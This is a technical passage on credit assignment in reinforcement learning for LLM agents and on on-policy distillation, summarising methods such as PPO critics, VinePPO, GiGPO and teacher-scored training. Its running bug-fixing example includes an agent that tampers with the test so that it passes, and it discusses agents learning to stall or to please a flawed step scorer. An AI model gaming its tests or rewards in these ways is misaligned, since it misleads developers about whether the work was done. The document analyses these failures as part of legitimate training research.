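Longer tasks make the problem worse. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, puts typical agent tasks at 10 to more than 100 turns. In one software-engineering setup, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. Suppose an attempt has 50 turns and only one choice affects the result. The other 49 turns have a true advantage of zero, but the single score still makes the choices in them more or less likely at random. All turns share the same weights, so if each turn's contribution to the update is independent and similar in size, the update has about 50 times the variance that the important turn alone would produce.

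Zhang cautions that no single multiplier applies in every case, because the noise also depends on the baseline and on how updates from different turns are correlated. The survey also describes RAGEN, an experiment in which agents trained with one score per attempt began repeating the same safe actions.

### Learned value estimates

To reduce the noise, PPO's second model, called a value network or critic, predicts from a history how the attempt will end. Developers train it to minimise the squared difference between its prediction $\hat V(h_t)$ and the actual result. Leaving out any discount for delay, the advantage of a turn is then

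$$\hat A_t = r_t + \hat V(h_{t+1}) - \hat V(h_t)$$

where $r_t$ is the reward received on that turn, usually zero until the end. With a perfect critic, reading the file gets 0 + 0.5 − 0.4 = +0.1 whether or not the attempt later passes.

PPO usually also adds the differences from later turns, with weights $\lambda, \lambda^2, \dots$ that shrink with distance. The estimate relies entirely on the critic at $\lambda = 0$, while at $\lambda = 1$ it is the actual result minus $\hat V(h_t)$, which is noisier but less affected by the critic's errors.

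Critics can make serious errors. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) compared the estimates of a 7-billion-parameter model's critic on maths problems with the success rate of 256 continuations from each step. The critic looked well trained by the usual measure, explaining 70% to 90% of the variation in results, but for most of the training run it did little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps.

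A critic can explain most of the variation in outcomes just by distinguishing easy problems from hard ones, but an advantage is a small difference between two predictions. If the critic in the example predicts 0.45 before the agent reads the file and 0.42 afterwards, both predictions are within 0.08 of the true values, but reading the file gets an advantage of −0.03, so training discourages it. The critic also needs a lot of GPU memory, 112 gigabytes including its optimizer for a 7-billion-parameter model.

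Zhou, Zanette and colleagues (2024), in *ArCHer*, train the critic on whole turns instead of tokens. It has two parts, fitted so that

$$Q(h,a) \approx r + \gamma V(h'), \qquad V(h) \approx \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[Q(h,a)\big]$$

where $h'$ is the history after the tool's reply and $\gamma$ is a discount slightly below 1. Every token in the turn then gets the advantage $Q(h,a) - V(h)$. Predictions have to pass back through dozens of turns, as opposed to thousands of tokens, so errors have fewer chances to build up. In the worst case that Zhou and colleagues analyse, the bound on the squared error is $\gamma\sqrt{L}$ times larger for a token-level critic, where $L$ is the maximum number of tokens in a turn. For $\gamma = 0.95$ and 64 tokens, that is a factor of 7.6.

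In Twenty Questions, where the agent guesses a hidden word, PPO needed more than 100,000 attempts to reach an average score that ArCHer reached with fewer than 1,000. Much of this advantage probably comes from reusing old data. ArCHer's critic learns from all earlier attempts, while PPO discards them. When ArCHer kept only the latest 48 attempts, it became unstable. Most of the experiments used GPT-2, a model with about 100 million parameters, so the hundredfold reduction may not carry over to current agents.

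### Fresh continuations and branching

A developer can avoid the critic by measuring the chance of success directly. VinePPO stops at an intermediate point, has the model finish the attempt $K$ times from there, and averages the results:

$$\hat V(h_t) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R(\eta_k)$$

Here $R(\eta_k)$ is the result of continuation $\eta_k$. The advantage of a step is the value estimate after it minus the value estimate before it, and all tokens in the step share that advantage. The continuations are used only to estimate values, so the model doesn't train on them.

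When the chance of success is 50%, an estimate from the default nine continuations has a standard deviation of 0.17, compared with 0.5 for a single result. Nine more attempts with the same beginning would reduce the noise about as much, so the method has little advantage at a first turn like the one in the bug-fixing example. It helps more once the result is nearly settled. If the model would succeed from some point whatever it did, every continuation from before or after a later step succeeds, so that step gets exactly zero credit. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps in maths solutions hardly change the chance of success.

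On the same hardware, VinePPO reached PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time for a 1.1-billion-parameter model and two thirds of the time for a 7-billion-parameter one. Each round of training took up to five times as long as PPO's for the smaller model and up to twice as long for the larger, but VinePPO needed 9 times fewer updates for the smaller model and 2.8 times fewer for the larger. Raising the number of continuations from one to nine improved accuracy and shortened the total training time. All these tests used maths problems without tools.

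Branching methods also train on the continuations. The agent works up to some turn, and several attempts continue separately from there. The method scores each branching point by the average result of the attempts that continue from it. In the bug-fixing example, on average, three of six continuations would pass after reading, and two of six after a blind edit. The difference in pass rate, 0.5 − 0.33 = 0.17, equals the gap between the two true advantages.

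Sharing the early turns saves the most compute when the branch comes late. Eight continuations from turn 40 of a 50-turn task take 80 turns, compared with 400 for eight full attempts. Zhang's survey describes several ways to choose the branching points. SPO divides a maths solution where the reasoning moves to a new subproblem, TEMPO builds a tree of alternative solutions, and AT²PO applies tree search to an agent's turns. The survey rates the evidence for SPO as strong and for TEMPO as limited but suggestive.

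For an agent, both continuations and branches require the developer to restore the environment to its state at the turn where they start. A model needs only the first half of a maths solution to continue from there, but a coding agent also needs the files, installed packages and running programs as they were at that turn. Restoring a container or browser session can take seconds or minutes. Some actions, such as sending a real message, can't be undone.

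### Comparing actions taken from the same situation

Attempts at the same task often pass through the same situation without any deliberate branching. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, use these coincidences in a method called GiGPO. It looks through a group of eight attempts for repeated states of the environment, such as the same page of search results, and compares the actions taken there:

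$$A^S_{i,t} = R_{i,t} - \operatorname{mean}\{R_{j,u} : s_{j,u} = s_{i,t}\}$$

Here $s_{i,t}$ is the state at turn $t$ of attempt $i$, and $R_{i,t}$ is the reward that followed, discounted for delay. Some versions also divide by the standard deviation. GiGPO adds this advantage to the ordinary advantage computed for the whole attempt.

Suppose two agents reach the same results page in WebShop, a simulated shopping site. The first opens the wrong product, goes back, opens the right one and buys it. The second clicks through to the next page and never finds the product. If each turn of delay multiplies the reward by 0.9, opening the right product earns 0.9, opening the wrong one earns 0.9³ = 0.729, and going to the next page earns 0. Subtracting the mean of 0.543 gives advantages of +0.357, +0.186 and −0.543. The ranking is right, but opening the wrong product still gets a positive advantage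 because the first agent later succeeded. It ranks below opening the right product only because of the discount, which also makes the agent prefer quick solutions.

GiGPO improves the baseline but doesn't average over what happens after an action. In the bug-fixing example, all attempts start in the same state, so the step-level comparison at the first turn is the same as the comparison of whole attempts. If an attempt fails after reading, the reading step still gets −0.4. At the second turn, the comparison includes only attempts with the same first action, so the baseline after reading is 0.5 and a successful fix correctly gets +0.5.

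Even so, a 7-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 77.6% with GRPO to 90.2% in the household tasks of ALFWorld, and from 66.1% to 75.2% in WebShop. Both methods used the same number of attempts and the same settings. The extra calculation added 0.54 seconds to each training round of about 363 seconds, an increase of roughly 0.15%.

In ALFWorld, more than 65% of the groups contained at least two visits to the same state. Repeats are probably rarer in programming, where two agents seldom leave a project in exactly the same state. If no state recurs, GiGPO is the same as GRPO. *STAPO* (2026) requires exact matches for structured observations but accepts similar ones for free text. This finds more repeats at the risk of treating different situations as the same.

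Comparing actions taken from identical states can still mislead if the state leaves out earlier progress. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, give an example from ALFWorld in which an agent stands empty-handed at the same countertop twice, but by the second visit it has already found and moved the object it needs. Suppose 30% of attempts succeed from the first situation and 80% from the second, whatever the agent does next. If agents mostly open a drawer on the first visit and walk to the fridge on the second, the comparison will wrongly suggest that walking to the fridge greatly improves the chance of success.

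The method, MCGPO, therefore also matches attempts on how many parts of the task the agent has completed. It splits the eight attempts in half, takes pairs of decisions from one half and uses the results of the other to judge which decision was better. It gives less weight to comparisons based on few attempts. The baseline was GraphGPO, which merges the visited states into a graph and was already stronger than GiGPO. MCGPO improved on GraphGPO by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points with two older models and by 4.0 and 5.2 points with two newer ones. The smallest gain, 0.47 points on WebShop, is far smaller than the standard deviation between training runs, which was 5.0 points. MCGPO also uses details from WebShop's scoring program to track progress, so it has more information than a pass or fail result.

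### Scores for individual steps

A process reward model scores each step of an attempt, whereas an outcome reward model scores only the finished attempt. Some process reward models judge whether a step is correct. Others predict whether the attempt will succeed from that step, which makes them very similar to a critic.

Early work used these models to choose among answers. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), a model trained on step labels was better at picking a correct solution out of 500 than models trained only on outcomes. The experiment involved no RL, so it didn't test whether an agent trained with such a model improves faster.

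Human step labels are expensive, so researchers have found ways to derive step labels from outcomes. Math-Shepherd, one of the methods in Zhang's survey, samples continuations from each step and labels the step correct if enough of them reach the right answer. *AutoPSV* (2024) trains a scorer on final results alone and applies it to unfinished solutions. If the scorer fits perfectly, its output is the probability that the solution will reach the right answer. A fall from 0.5 to 0.1 after a step, a relative drop of 80%, would mark that step as a probable error.

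Agents are harder to score than maths solutions because the value of a search or a command often depends on a reply that hasn't arrived yet. According to Zhang's survey, AgentPRM avoids rerunning the environment by training its scorer like a critic, using each prediction to update the one before it. This took about an eighth as many samples as labelling by continuations. SWEET-RL gives the scorer information that the agent won't have, such as the reference answer. TARL uses a language model to judge each turn, which raised the pass rate on τ-bench by at least 6%.

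### Estimating credit and changing the objective

A developer can use step scores to estimate how much each turn contributed to the final result, while keeping the final result as the only reward. If the estimates are accurate, they reduce noise without changing which policy is best. A developer can also add the scores to the reward, but this trains the agent to collect them and can change which policy is best.

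Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, identify a kind of step reward that is safe to add. Take any fixed policy $\mu$ and reward each action by its advantage under $\mu$, meaning how much the action would raise the chance of success if $\mu$ took over afterwards. Over a whole attempt by policy $\pi$, these rewards add up on average to

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_t A^\mu(h_t,a_t)\Big] = S(\pi) - S(\mu)$$

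where $S$ is the success rate. The last term is a constant, so the policy that collects the most step reward is also the policy that succeeds most often.

Rewarding each action by the chance of success itself, $Q^\mu$, doesn't have this property. Suppose an agent can apply a quick patch, which works 70% of the time whatever it does next, or investigate first. After investigating, $\mu$ succeeds only 20% of the time, but the best next action always works. Under the $Q^\mu$ reward, the quick patch earns 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4 over two turns, and investigating followed by the best action earns 0.2 + 1 = 1.2. Training would therefore favour the patch, even though it succeeds less often.

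If each action is rewarded by its advantage, the patch gets $0.7 - c$, where $c$ is the chance of success at the start. Investigating gets $0.2 - c$ and the best action after it gets another 0.8, for a total of $1 - c$, so training favours the plan that always works. If the agent can also choose how many turns to take, rewarding the chance of success can teach it to stall, since each reread of a file would bring the same reward again. Rewarding advantages gives it no reason to stall this way, because a pointless reread has an advantage of zero.

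Even safe step rewards can weaken the effect of a KL penalty. Adding them at full weight to the final reward doubles the incentive to succeed, which has the same effect as halving $\beta$. In the bug-fixing example, with an original $\beta$ of 0.5, this would raise the target pass rate from 83% to 97%. The guarantee also assumes accurate advantages. A process reward model that gives higher scores to tidy formatting will train an agent to format tidily, whether or not that helps it complete the task. Jia and colleagues prove a bound in which the damage from such scoring errors can grow in proportion to the number of turns.

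PURE, another method in Zhang's survey, tries to limit such exploitation by setting the value of a point in the solution to the lowest score among the steps that follow it. An agent then can't make up for an error by adding many safe, high-scoring steps.

Even when $\beta$ is zero, better credit estimates can affect which of several equally successful policies training produces, because they change the order in which the model learns how to act at different turns.

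### Hindsight and counterfactual comparison

A further group of methods waits until the attempt is over and then asks how much each turn mattered. C3 scores a turn by

$$c_t = R(\tau) - \hat R(\tau_{\setminus t})$$

where the second term is the predicted result if some default action had replaced the turn. HCAPO gives a language model the completed attempt and has it generate alternatives for each turn. CCPO treats each turn like a treatment in a medical trial and estimates its effect from an assumed model of cause and effect. These methods need extra calls to a language model but avoid rerunning the environment.

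The score depends on the chosen default. In the bug-fixing example, reading scores 0.17 compared with a blind edit, but only 0.1 compared with the base model's usual mixture of reading and blind edits. The score can also still be noisy. If the default is a blind edit with a predicted pass rate of 1/3, reading gets +0.67 when the attempt passes and −0.33 when it fails, a spread as wide as when each attempt gets a single score. Zhang points out that knowing the result doesn't by itself separate luck from a real contribution. The predicted outcome of the default is also only as good as the model's prediction of what the tools would have returned.

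### What an activity log can't reveal

According to Zhang's survey, comparing two actions measures a causal effect if the developer runs each one after restoring everything that could affect the result to its condition just before the action. The same policy must also finish both attempts, and the same verifier must judge them. The average difference in results over many such pairs is then an unbiased estimate of the effect of choosing one action over the other.

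Recorded text alone may not reveal even whether an action helps or harms. Suppose a hidden setting in the software that runs the agent is on half of the time. When it is on, the agent always clears the cache before running the tests, and when it is off, the agent never does. The log doesn't record the setting, and every attempt passes. Two different worlds would produce exactly this log:

| Hidden setting | In the log | Result of the opposite choice, first world | Result of the opposite choice, second world |
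|---|---|---|---|
| On | clears the cache, passes | fails | passes |
| Off | leaves the cache, passes | passes | fails |

In the first world, clearing the cache is necessary when the setting is on and harmless when it is off, so on average it raises the pass rate by 1/2. In the second, clearing the cache makes no difference when the setting is on and breaks the build when it is off, so on average it lowers the pass rate by 1/2. More logs of the same kind wouldn't help us tell the two worlds apart, because they would look the same in both.

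Ordinary on-policy RL mostly avoids this problem. The model chooses its actions at random, with probabilities that depend only on the history it has read, so hidden conditions average out as they do in a randomised trial, and the single score per attempt is right on average. The problem returns when something outside the recorded history, such as another agent or a person, influences the choice, or when a method compares actions using only a summary of the history, as in the countertop example.

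Restoring an environment imperfectly causes a milder form of the same problem. Feeding the old text back to the model doesn't restore changed files, and it may not reproduce the model's internal state exactly. Zhang recommends running the same branch several times to see how much the results differ when nothing has changed.

### Gains at equal compute

The most useful comparison would give every method the same total compute, including what it spends on continuations, critics and judges. Zhang checked 42 studies in detail. Forty compared their method with one that scores whole attempts, but only 19 fully matched the model, data and budget, and only 10 repeated the training to measure how much results vary. The survey found no systematic answer to whether a developer should spend a fixed budget on more attempts or on assigning credit more accurately within fewer attempts.

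VinePPO saves time on the same hardware, and GiGPO's gain comes with the same number of attempts and almost the same training time. ArCHer's hundredfold saving is measured in attempts, not compute. CARL, which updates the model only at turns where it was uncertain what to do, matched full training with 72% fewer gradient updates, but not necessarily 72% fewer attempts.

ALFWorld and WebShop provide the largest set of results for the same two models. The figures are percentages of tasks completed:

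| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 4.1 | 14.8 | 5.2 | 7.8 |
| PPO | 54.4 | 80.4 | 51.5 | 68.7 |
| GRPO | 72.8 | 77.6 | 56.8 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO | 86.1 | 90.2 | 67.4 | 75.2 |
| HCAPO | 87.0 | 91.4 | 68.5 | 73.8 |
| GraphGPO | 92.6 | 94.8 | 77.0 | 80.7 |
| MCGPO | 93.7 | 96.3 | 78.1 | 81.2 |

Feng and colleagues ran PPO, GRPO and GiGPO under the same conditions, and Zhang and colleagues did the same for GraphGPO and MCGPO. Other comparisons combine results from different training and evaluation procedures. For instance, HCAPO's results come from a separate study and are too close to GiGPO's to show which method is better.

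PPO did worse than GRPO with the smaller model and slightly better with the larger one, so a learned critic doesn't reliably improve results. GRPO also achieved most of the gain over the untrained models, although it gives every turn in an episode the same score. Episodes in both environments are fairly short, with limits of 50 turns in ALFWorld and 15 in WebShop. Zhang conjectures that better credit assignment will deserve a larger share of the budget as tasks get longer.

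### Whether outcome rewards are enough

A developer can give the steps of an attempt different scores even when the reward depends only on the final result. VinePPO and GiGPO, for example, both derive a separate advantage for each step from final results. Developers still have to determine whether final results contain enough information or whether they also need to collect labels for individual steps.

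Jia and colleagues prove that final results are enough in principle. Take $n$ recorded attempts of $H$ turns, each with only a total reward, and fit a reward for every situation and action so that the sums match the totals. For any new policy, the error in its predicted success is at most of order

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log|\mathcal R|}{n}}$$

where $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of reward functions under consideration. $C$ is the largest factor by which the new policy takes any action in any situation more often than the policy that produced the data. Learning from outcomes is therefore at most polynomially harder than learning from step rewards, and Jia and colleagues conclude that any large gap in practice probably comes from the algorithms.

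This leaves room for big practical differences. Under the bound, doubling the number of turns can require eight times as many attempts for the same precision. The bound is most useful when many different paths lead to the same situation. A language model conditions on its full history, so each path leads to its own situation and $C$ compares whole trajectories. If a new policy doubled the probability of its chosen action on each of 50 turns, $C$ would be $2^{50}$, or about a quadrillion.

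*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) constructs a case in which step labels help a great deal. Several solution generators succeed equally often overall, but each is more likely to err at a different hidden step. A verifier trained only on final answers has to search for that step, and it needs about $n/\ln n$ times as many examples as one trained on step labels, where $n$ is now the number of steps. The ratio is 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100. This agrees with the result of Jia and colleagues, since the ratio grows more slowly than the number of steps. This saving applies to training a verifier, and a developer would still have to weigh it against the cost of labelling every step.

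## On-policy distillation: a teacher scores the student's own tokens

In on-policy distillation, a teacher model scores every token the student writes, so training doesn't require step labels, demonstrations or a verifier.

*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) traces the method to GKD and MiniLLM, both from 2023. GKD compares the teacher's and student's predictions for each next token in text the student wrote, while MiniLLM minimises the reverse KL between their distributions over whole responses. The developers of Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 have since adopted on-policy distillation.

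### The algorithm

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a report by an American AI company, describes a simple version that reuses ordinary RL software. Write $\mu$ for the teacher's policy, $y_i$ for the $i$-th token the student wrote and $h_i$ for the history before it. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The student attempts a batch of tasks, and the software records the probability the student gave to each token it chose.
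2. The teacher reads the same text and computes its own probability for each of those tokens.
3. The difference between the log-probabilities becomes the token's advantage:

$$\delta_i = \log \mu(y_i\mid h_i) - \log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid h_i)$$

4. An RL update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely.

When the student is an agent, both models read the tools' replies, but a mask excludes those tokens from the loss. The student needs one pass per token to write a text, while the large teacher can score the finished text in a single pass, so the teacher does relatively little of the work.

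If we treat each action in the bug-fixing example as a single token, the teacher gives these scores to the base model's attempts (rounded separately, so the totals can differ in the last digit):

| Trajectory | First action | Second action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads, then fixes the bug | +0.86 | +0.59 | +1.45 |
| Reads, then fails | +0.86 | −1.61 | −0.74 |
| Edits blind, then fixes the bug | −2.48 | +1.44 | −1.05 |
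| Edits blind, then tampers with the test | −2.48 | −2.12 | −4.61 |
| Edits blind, then fails | −2.48 | −0.87 | −3.35 |

Reading gets a score of $\ln(0.95/0.4)$, and a blind edit gets $\ln(0.05/0.6)$. Tampering passes the tests but gets the lowest total because this teacher almost never tampers.

### From the reverse KL to a score for each token

The scores come from the reverse KL between the student's and the teacher's distributions over whole trajectories. Written out with all its factors, it is

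$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\theta}\left[\log\frac{q(x)\prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)\,P_{\text{env}}(o_t\mid h_t,a_t)}{q(x)\prod_t \mu(a_t\mid h_t)\,P_{\text{env}}(o_t\mid h_t,a_t)}\right]$$

Both models face the same tasks and the same tools, so $q$ and $P_{\text{env}}$ cancel. Splitting each action into its tokens leaves

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_\mu) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\theta}\Big[\sum_i \delta_i\Big]$$

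Raising the average total score therefore lowers the reverse KL by the same amount. In the example, the base model's average total is −1.76. The highest possible average is zero, and the student reaches it only when its distribution equals the teacher's. SFT on the teacher's trajectories has the same target, which includes the 10.9% of attempts in which the teacher fails.

Differentiating gives a policy gradient:

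$$-\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\theta}\Big[\sum_i\Big(\sum_{j\ge i}\delta_j\Big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid h_i)\Big]$$

The weight on token $i$ is its own score plus the scores of all later tokens. Scores from earlier tokens are already fixed when the student chooses token $i$, so they act like a constant baseline and drop out.

### The usual shortcut

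Most implementations credit each token only with its own score and ignore its effect on the scores of later tokens. In the example, the later score averages −0.51 after reading and −0.69 after a blind edit. Including it would lower the first action's score from +0.86 to +0.35 for reading and from −2.48 to −3.18 for a blind edit. The expected update depends only on the gap between these two scores, which would grow slightly, from 3.35 to 3.53.

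The shortcut reduces noise. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the worst-case bound on the gradient's variance grows with the square of the number of tokens under the shortcut and with the fourth power under the full formula. *ADWIN* (2026) adds that a developer can compute the shortcut's update before the student finishes its attempt. Thinking Machines Lab saw no improvement from giving later tokens some weight. However, Song and Zheng describe a study in which moderate weight on later tokens worked better than full weight, which quickly destroyed the variety of the student's output.

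A student that can match its teacher at every history learns the same behavior with or without the shortcut. A weaker student may copy the teacher's choices without the skill to make them work. Suppose a teacher reads the file before editing half the time and fixes 90% of bugs either way. The student matches the teacher after reading, but when it edits without reading, it fixes only 1/6 of bugs and can't improve. With the shortcut, it learns to read half the time and fixes 53% of bugs. With the full formula, it reads 82% of the time and fixes 76%, because editing without reading leads to actions that the teacher scores badly. Always reading would fix 90%, but neither version trains the student to maximize the number of bugs fixed.

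### Departures from the teacher's habits

The score measures how far the student departed from what the teacher would have done, and *OPPO* (2026) points out that it does not depend on how the attempt ended. In the table, a failed attempt that began with reading has a higher total than a successful one that began with a blind edit. The score can also penalize a harmless habit more than tampering. If the student prints a file with one command 90% of the time and the teacher uses that command 1% of the time, choosing it scores −4.50.

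At best, the scores show where an attempt went wrong. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, the student answers a question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The right answer is zero because the ice cubes melt, but the student treats the question as plain arithmetic. The teacher gives low scores to tokens that begin the misleading phrases, but doesn't penalise the wrong final answer because it is predictable from the reasoning before it.

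In *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026) measured how well such scores agree with what helps the student answer correctly. They tested students of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters with eight teachers, some of which were the student itself given extra information. For each question, they ran tens of thousands of additional attempts to estimate how different next tokens changed the chance of a correct answer. They then compared the distillation update with the update that would raise that chance fastest, on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical).

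On reading-comprehension questions, the average agreement was only about 0.03, and it varied enormously from token to token. The teacher gave some tokens low scores because of style, such as "four" instead of "4". A small positive average can still add up over many tokens if the irrelevant parts cancel out. Agreement was higher on failed attempts than on successful ones (0.044 versus 0.011 for the smaller student).

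Training mostly on hard problems doesn't necessarily exploit this. In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student on 904 maths problems that it often got wrong. The KL to the teacher kept falling, but accuracy also fell in all eight configurations they counted, some of which trained small add-on modules instead of the student's own weights. They suggest that once the student has made an error, the teacher's scores can teach it to continue more like the teacher would from that point, without correcting the error. The size of the drop is very uncertain, because the main test had only 30 problems and three runs of one configuration changed accuracy by −6.7, −20.0 and 0 points. The same software raised a smaller student's accuracy on easier problems from 43.6% to 48.2%.

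A developer who has a verifier can compare its results with the teacher's scores. *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trains only on attempts where the two agree: successes to which the teacher assigns a higher probability than the student does, and failures to which it assigns a lower one. In the bug-fixing example, this would drop both kinds of passing attempt that begin with a blind edit. That would remove the penalty for a lucky repair, but also the direct penalty for tampering.

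### Training costs

Thinking Machines Lab presents a comparison of reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation from the technical report on Qwen3, a family of models from Alibaba. Both methods started from a model that had already had supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's outputs. The comparison uses AIME 2024, a set of competition maths problems, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

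| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the teacher's outputs | 55.0% | 55.6% | not reported |
| Then RL | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

Distillation scored higher with a tenth of the compute. The 1,800 hours presumably exclude training the teacher, so the saving applies when a developer already has a good teacher.

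Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on 400,000 teacher-written examples, which brought it to 60% on AIME 2024. On-policy distillation then raised its score to 70% in about 150 steps, using about 77,000 prompts. By extrapolation, SFT would have needed about 2 million examples to reach 70%. On that estimate, distillation takes about a ninth of the compute if the examples already exist and about a thirtieth if the teacher has to write them. The lab had planned to use a 32-billion-parameter teacher but found that an 8-billion-parameter one worked slightly better.

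In a more direct comparison of distillation with RL, Thinking Machines Lab trained the base model with RL on maths problems, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy reached the teacher's level in fewer than 10 steps, compared with 70 for RL. Distillation used 50 to 100 times less compute overall, partly because it worked with shorter attempts and smaller batches.

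This omits the compute needed to find the policy. A developer who starts with only the base model has to run RL and then distillation, which takes more compute than RL alone. Thinking Machines Lab interprets the result similarly, saying that RL uses most of its compute to search for a good strategy and that distillation is a shortcut for learning one that somebody has already found. Distillation saves compute when one teacher serves several students, or when a developer wants to restore an ability that later training damaged.

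### Bits per episode

Thinking Machines Lab attributes the difference in speed to how much information each attempt provides. A pass/fail result provides at most one bit on average, however long the attempt. The average is 0.97 bits at a pass rate of 40% and 0.08 bits at 1%. Distillation provides a score for every token, so the information can grow in proportion to the length of the attempt.

In the bug-fixing example, the shortcut's average push on the log-odds of reading is 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.23 across single attempts. RL with one score per attempt has an average push of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.24. RL therefore needs about 430 times as many attempts to estimate its push with the same relative precision.

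Counting bits overstates distillation's advantage over RL when many scores carry little information. *Scaling Reasoning Efficiently via Relaxed On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that most scores are close to zero, with a long tail of strongly negative ones. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that replacing each score with +1 or −1 is enough, so training can work with a single bit per token. Distillation's bits also reflect the teacher's preferences rather than whether the attempt worked, which is what RL's single bit records.

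Because the teacher scores every token, a developer can reuse prompts. Thinking Machines Lab trained the base model on a single maths problem for 20 steps, with 256 attempts per step, and the model roughly matched its teacher on AIME 2024.

### Which teachers help

A teacher that succeeds more often than the student can still make it worse, at least at first. Suppose a student chooses among three fixes that work 100%, 60% and 40% of the time:

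| Fix works | Student | Teacher | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2% | 50% | +3.22 |
| 60% | 49% | 10% | −1.59 |
| 40% | 49% | 40% | −0.20 |

The teacher succeeds in 72% of attempts and the student in 51%. But the student almost never tries the best fix, so the first updates mainly shift probability from the fix that works 60% of the time to the one that works 40% of the time, and the student's success rate falls. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) proves that this can happen with three options, even when the teacher is much better than the student.

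One kind of teacher avoids the problem. *A Good Self-Teacher Meets the Student Where They Are* (2026) shows that the distillation update points in the same direction as the reward gradient if the teacher is the student's own policy, tilted towards better actions. With the best achievable policy from KL-penalised RL as the teacher,

$$\mu(a\mid h) = \pi_\theta(a\mid h)\,e^{(Q(h,a)-V(h))/\beta} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \delta = \frac{Q(h,a)-V(h)}{\beta}$$

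and the score is the advantage divided by $\beta$. Such a teacher also inherits the verifier's mistakes. With $\beta = 0.5$ in the bug-fixing example, it would score tampering at +0.86 after a blind edit, where the independent teacher gave −2.12.

This may be why teachers made by RL from the student itself do so well. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails*, compared seven pairs of models over 200 updates:

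| Task and student | Teacher | Gain in accuracy (points) | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, Qwen3-4B | the student after RL | 7.70 | 77.4% |
| Code, Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B | 0.75 | 13.0% |
| Maths, Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B after RL | 22.83 | 47.5% |
| Maths, Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | 2.07 | 14.3% |
| Maths, R1-Distill-1.5B | the student after RL | 12.03 | 70.7% |
| Maths, R1-Distill-1.5B | R1-Distill-7B after RL | 6.27 | 20.2% |
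| Maths, R1-Distill-1.5B | R1-Distill-7B | 2.80 | 15.6% |

With the larger teachers, the loss stopped falling early even though the student and teacher still disagreed. Judging teachers by how much of the student-teacher gap was closed favours those only slightly better than the student, and the biggest gain in points came from a larger teacher. Every student, though, did better with a teacher that had additional RL than with one that didn't.

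*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) proposes two conditions for the method to succeed. The teacher and student need compatible ways of reasoning, which show up as overlap between the tokens to which each assigns the highest probability. The teacher also needs to have knowledge that the student hasn't already gained from similar training.

A test of teacher-student compatibility used two teachers that scored about equally well on maths. The student, a base model, learned more from a teacher made by applying RL to a larger base model than from one that had gone through Qwen's standard post-training. The likely tokens of the teacher it learned more from also overlapped more with its own at the start of distillation.

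To test whether a teacher must know something the student doesn't, they took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had improved through RL and distilled it from its own pre-RL version. It lost almost exactly what it had gained from RL. They then repeated the test with a 7-billion-parameter teacher from the same family as the pre-RL model. This teacher scored slightly higher than the student, but the student fell to the same level as in the first test. It had copied the teacher's way of reasoning without gaining its accuracy.

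SFT on the teacher's outputs has had mixed results in helping teacher-student pairs for which distillation fails. It helped Li, Zuo and colleagues, whose student was a base model. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues tried it on two pairs in which the student had already gone through much the same training as the teacher. Final accuracy was 40.2% with SFT and 42.7% without it for one pair, and 22.6% and 22.7% for the other. SFT may therefore help when the teacher's style of reasoning is unfamiliar to the student, but not when the teacher has nothing new to offer.

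Researchers also disagree about what to measure before choosing a teacher. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) argues that a teacher's scores should separate the student's correct attempts from its incorrect ones. But separating whole attempts is evidently not sufficient, since Li, Zuo and colleagues found that a teacher that failed did this as well as one that succeeded. Given one correct and one incorrect attempt, the failing teacher scored the correct one higher 75% of the time and the successful teacher 73%.

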